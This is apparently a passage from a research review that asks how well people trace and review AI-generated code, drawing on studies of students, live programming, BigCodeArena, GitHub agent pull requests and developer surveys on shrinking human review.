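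These students corrected themselves because an interviewer who knew they were wrong told them to look again. A reviewer working alone doesn't get that prompt. Hassan and colleagues found that unsuccessful students tended to be overconfident or unwilling to double-check, problems that more powerful tools would not necessarily fix.

### What a correct output leaves uncorrected

Seeing the right output may not correct a person's misunderstanding of how the code works. In *On Students' Ability to Resolve their own Tracing Errors through Code Execution* (Hassan and Zilles, 2022), students predicted what programs would print and then checked their answers with a tool. The analysis covers ten students who had made relevant mistakes, five who could only run the code and five who could step through it.

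Running the code was enough to correct mistakes about values. Some students thought inserting 8 into a list would replace the number already in that position. When they ran the code and saw the old number still there, they understood what had happened.

It did not correct mistakes about the order in which lines run. Several students did not know that `return` ends a function, a misunderstanding that would affect their reading of a function like this invented one:

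```python
def result(score):
    if score >= 50:
        return "pass"
    return "fail"
```

A student with this misconception would expect a score of 80 to produce both "pass" and "fail". Running the function gives only "pass". In a similar question, the students who could only run the code saw that their answer was wrong, but they decided they had misunderstood the conditions and kept their mistaken idea about `return`. Some of those who could step through the code saw execution stop at `return` and understood. Others saw the same thing and still explained it by the conditions or the indentation.

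No student using either tool corrected a misunderstanding that didn't change the answer. One student read `a and p >= 79` as if it compared both `a` and `p` with 79. The condition was false under either reading, so the student still got the right answer. A line-by-line debugger would not have helped much because it runs the whole condition as one step, but PLTutor's smaller steps might have helped.

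A correct run could falsely reassure reviewers in the same way. They may run a function, get the output they expected, and approve it while misunderstanding how it works, so they may be wrong about what it does with inputs they didn't try. Ten interviews can't show how common this mistake is, and the students interviewed were beginners.

### Live values beside AI-generated code

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing such help during review. In live programming, the editor constantly runs the code and shows its variables' values next to each line. Seventeen people, mostly university students, had to choose among a model's suggestions and correct them if necessary. Eight had the live display, and nine had an ordinary editor with a button to run the code. The suggestions came from models that are now very old.

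One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, in a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. All five suggestions were wrong, and a typical one returned the wrong pair when there was a tie. The table traces such a function on the word "banana", a short example invented for this report.

| Pair | Times it occurs | Most common pair so far |
|---|---|---|
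| ba | 1 | ba |
| an | 2 | an |
| na | 2 | na |
| Return | – | **na, should be an** |

People can notice the tie straight away if they see the counts, but if they see only the output, "na", they have to count the pairs to discover the mistake. Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem from intermediate values such as the counts, and the other three found it in other ways. Three of the nine without the display submitted a faulty program that they believed was correct. One of them had never run the code, and the other two had each run only one suggestion. One of the three had relied on a comment that described alphabetical order, which the code did not implement.

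The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Everyone with the live display judged the suggestions properly within the ten minutes allowed. Three people without it ran out of time before they finished checking. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this under-reliance on the AI, but these people seem to have been more slow than distrustful. One had to add code to print each suggestion's result and run the suggestions one by one, and then forgot "which ones looked decent".

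In each task, three of the nine people without the live display failed and none of the eight with it did, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least one, compared with none of the eight with it. That comparison gives a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers did not plan it, and choosing a test after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely.

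The live display made a fault easier to recognise, but people did not have to think of an input that exposed it, because the text the researchers supplied already contained a tie. If the text had had a single most common pair, the display would have shown nothing wrong. The display also did not make the tie problem much easier to fix, and some people who had it ran out of time while trying.

Everyone in the experiment could run the code, so the live display's advantage was convenience. People without it had to decide what to print, add the print statement, run the program and match each output to a line, and people often skip checks that take effort. In the task about dogs, the group with the display spent about 14% of their time in the panel where they read suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less effort and frustration. But Ferdowsi and colleagues did not measure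 participants' tracing ability, so we can't tell from their results whether weak tracers benefited most.

### What BigCodeArena measured

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people judge generated code poorly without running it. In October 2025 they introduced BigCodeArena, where a user asks for a program, two unnamed models each write one, and the user can try both before voting for the better one. In one example, two versions of a photo gallery website both look reasonable as code, but only one displays a good grid of pictures.

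Zhuo and colleagues did not test their argument on people. When they compiled their ranking of models, they discarded conversations in which nobody had run the code, leaving 4,731 votes. Two experts, who also ran the code, later judged 470 of these comparisons again and agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time. The votes were therefore fairly consistent, but no group judged the same programs by reading alone.

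The earlier studies they cite offer only indirect support, because none compared people's verdicts on a program with and without running it. Détienne and Soloway asked experts to fill in missing lines, Lopez and colleagues analysed a written exam, and Hassan and colleagues gave every student a tool.

Zhuo and colleagues did make that comparison for AI judges. They gave 15 models the same pairs of programs and asked which program in each pair was better, or whether it was a tie. They counted how often each model agreed with the human vote, first with only the code and then with the results of running it, such as text or screenshots. The table gives the figures for four of the judges.

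| AI judge | Agreement from code alone | Agreement with execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with people more often when they had the results. The median change was a gain of about 5 percentage points. The other two judges, both versions of InternVL3, agreed much less often.

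Part of the gain is almost built in, because voters chose by looking at the running programs and a screenshot shows an AI judge what they saw. Agreement with a vote is also different from correctness, since people may prefer the more attractive of two invoice pages even if it adds up the bill wrongly. The results are good evidence that seeing a program run helps an AI predict human preferences, but weak evidence about how well a person can find faults by reading code.

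Users of the platform also tried the programs only briefly. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 5,557 sessions in which users interacted with a running program, and 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. In the most common type of session, users clicked about six times on average. They were mostly unpaid volunteers choosing between two programs, and had less reason to be careful than a professional reviewer. In half a minute, a user can see that a web page is broken but would usually miss a fault like the one in `largest`.

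### Does running the code make tracing unnecessary?

A computer can trace code without error, so a reviewer largely doesn't need to. In the earlier example, running the code would help the reviewer as much as perfect tracing would, but the reviewer would still have to do the other three steps.

Running code can also make the choice of each input matter less, because trying another one takes little time. For `largest`, a random list of five numbers has a 1 in 32 chance of containing only negatives. The table gives the chance of getting at least one such list in several attempts.

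| Random lists tried | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 22 | 50% |
| 100 | 96% |

The students in the exam experiment tried three or four inputs, which would rarely be enough to find a wrong output. A computer can try 100 lists in an instant, but only about three of the outputs would be wrong, and few people would check all 100 by eye. An assertion that the result must be in the list would catch every wrong output, if someone had thought to write it. Automation can therefore take over the tracing and much of the search for inputs, but a person or another program still has to check whether the outputs are right. In the Auckland course where students repaired code after failed tests, hidden tests had already done this checking for them.

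Someone who notices that `best` starts at 0 can show the bug with one well-chosen list, but noticing it requires reading the code and thinking about what could go wrong, which running the code does not do. Reviewers who run code must still choose inputs and recognise wrong outputs, but this is a weak argument for tracing tests, because those tests supply the input. A tracing score should therefore predict success less well when reviewers can run the code than when they can only read it, unless learning to trace also teaches people which inputs to try.

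Tracing keeps more of its value when code is hard to run. A reviewer can't casually try out a program that deletes customer records or sends real payments, and a fault that appears only when two people book the same seat at once may not show up in a hundred runs. Ferdowsi and colleagues kept to small, self-contained tasks because live displays work poorly with complex programs and need short example inputs. For code like this, a reviewer may have to work through the steps by hand or build a safe copy of the system to run it in.

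## Workplace records and surveys of how AI-generated code is reviewed

People still review most AI-generated code at work, but many of them read only part of it, rely on running it, or approve it without comment. In the most detailed company records, AI systems were reviewing more changes than people were by early 2026. Many reviews therefore get too little time and attention for tracing skill to make a difference. None of these records or surveys measures how well reviewers trace code, so they can't show whether people who trace code well review it better.

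### Agent-written changes on GitHub

The largest public record comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. A person or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, others can comment on it, and someone responsible for the project merges it into the code or closes it. Many researchers use a collection called AIDev, which contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). They mostly analyse a subset of 33,596 with fuller review records, from projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of this subset, so averages across it mostly describe Codex's pull requests.

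In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted who had reviewed these pull requests and compared agent-written with human-written ones in projects that had both.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
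| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

People reviewed 16% of agent-written pull requests overall. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, they reviewed about 30% of each. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, so the low overall figure may reflect those projects more than how people treat agents. In projects with both kinds, 26% of human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of human comments on human-written code.

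These records are a poor measure of how much people read. Duma and colleagues had to count a request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had studied and silently approved it. They also counted "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, although anyone can type it without reading the code.

Comments on specific lines are better evidence that someone looked at the code, but they are uncommon. *AIDev* (2026) counts 19,450 of them in the subset. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they came from 3,177 pull requests, about 9% of the total, and AI reviewers may have written many of them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that reviewers raise concerns about documentation, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), style, testing and security. A reviewer can ask for better documentation or a tidier layout without tracing the code.

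Human review may have become more common since mid-2025, when those records end. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged agent-written requests had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. In 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The equivalent figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code therefore gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

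### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Projects accept most agent-written changes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), projects with at least 500 bookmarks had merged 61% of closed pull requests (6,774 of 11,048). The rate varies with the agent and the task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. For documentation changes, Codex's rate was 92%.

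A person who merges a change may have read every line, relied on the tests or looked only at the agent's summary. If a project's tests for `largest` used only positive numbers, the faulty function would pass them and a maintainer might well merge it. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports an automated analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that the fixes had introduced new problems, some severe.

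Rejection is no better as a sign of faults. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample in which pull requests were rejected mainly because reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other requests, or their code failed to build or pass its tests. Merge rates are also a poor way to compare reviewers. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the requests that only AI systems had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The human reviewers may have improved the changes, but maintainers may also have ignored changes they didn't want, leaving only an AI's comments.

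Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones, which could be because the tasks were simpler as well as because reviewers read less. Reviewers also seem to approve more as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed agent-written pull requests at least ten times during the first seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

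Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, because the people who approved more also commented less. They attribute the longer times to requests waiting in a queue, not to slower reading. But the drop in comments is weak evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. Approving more of the agents' code would also be reasonable if the code had improved, which Yu and colleagues did not measure.

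### Faults found after merging

Later repairs are better evidence of faults than acceptance, although they include only the faults that someone noticed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers and agents later changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but they corrected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate (plausible range 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

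Xia and Miller also looked at the share of requests each project merged without review. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of later changes to agent-written code, relative to human-written code, was about 6% higher. This fits the idea that review catches faults, but the measure includes every later change, not just repairs. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics in the analysis explained only about 6% of the variation between projects.

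Such results depend heavily on method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to go unchanged for longer than human code. The result for Devin, an agent that works on its own, was less stable. Its code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 cross-project analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they accounted for one edit often altering many lines in the same project. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding about corrections depended on how they decided which changes were repairs.

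Results on reversed changes are also mixed. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 26,283 merged requests, projects reversed Codex's changes within 90 days about half as often as human changes, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the other three agents did not clearly differ from the human rate. None of these rates measures review alone, because a low rate could mean that reviewers caught the faults, that the agent made few, or that nobody has noticed them yet.

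### More code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged. The records cover 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

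| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The number of requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many requests. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Together, these increases suggest that each reviewer faced about 3.5 times as many lines, though this estimate is rough because medians are a poor guide to totals. At that rate, someone who spent the same hours on review as before would have less than a third as much time per line.

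The share of requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and incidents. After allowing for size, author and month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, so people were not simply approving them. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so it may have been further along than most in adopting them.

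Reviewers are also leaving fewer comments per line of code in the public projects of AI developers and other large organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for others. Reviewers may still be doing as much work as before, because regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code. Reviewers could therefore write more comments in total but fewer per line. However, the paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

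Using an AI reviewer does not necessarily save people work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites GitHub's September 2026 announcement that this reviewer can now also approve pull requests, so a recorded approval may not come from a person.

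### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover reading that leaves no record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. University researchers ran both surveys. The third survey in the table, of 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe, comes from LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it, and Kerner reported the results in November 2026. None of the three samples is representative of developers in general.

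| Survey | Reading | Running or testing | Review by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 52% carefully review most or all of the code | 38% rely on automated tests | 12% rely on another AI tool |
| Latif and colleagues | 25% thoroughly read every line | 73% run the code, 27% use unit tests | Not reported |
| LeadDev | 82% say developers manually review most or all of the code | 11% mostly check that it runs and passes tests | 47% say agents review the code they wrote |

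Differences in the questions explain much of the disagreement. A developer can review a change manually without reading every line. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and at most 31% can have claimed to understand it fully. Wu and colleagues asked people about their own methods, while LeadDev asked whether their organisations relied on agents to review their own code.

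CodeRabbit benefits if human reviewers look overwhelmed, but the university survey also suggests that they are. In Wu's survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Even careful code review doesn't cover what the agent does while writing the code, such as running a command that deletes files. Of the respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely.

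In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. This is weak evidence of how many understood them that well, because the programmers who judged AI-generated assertions were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Experience may affect how much AI-generated code people read. In Latif's survey, about half of those with at least eight years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about one in ten of the others. Respondents who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53). But each person reported both, and someone who skims may never learn how many bugs they accepted.

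### Attention and tracing

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it will miss its faults, however well they can trace code. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer with a tracing accuracy of 0.5 had a 0.18 chance of finding a fault that shows on few inputs, and a reviewer with an accuracy of 0.9 had a 0.32 chance. Suppose 100 changes each contain one such fault, and reviewers read some of the changes closely and approve the rest without reading them.

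| Changes examined closely | Faults found, tracing at 0.5 | Faults found, tracing at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 100 | About 4 | About 7 |
| 42 of 100 | About 8 | About 14 |

Examining twice as many changes increases the number of faults found slightly more than this large improvement in tracing does. Reviewers who trace better still find 80% more faults in the changes they examine. But a workplace study that only counted the faults each reviewer found could be measuring how much time each had to read the changes.

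Choosing what to read therefore becomes a separate skill. Of LeadDev's respondents, 68% say reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that would help reviewers match their effort to the risk of each part of a change. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more, but has not shown that the tools would help people find faults.

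Tracing may matter most for the changes that a person reviews. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, authorisation rules and database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. Reviewers can't always run such code safely, so they may have to trace it. In Latif's survey, 66% of respondents said they checked AI-generated code by mentally tracing its logic, but the survey did not test how accurately they traced it.
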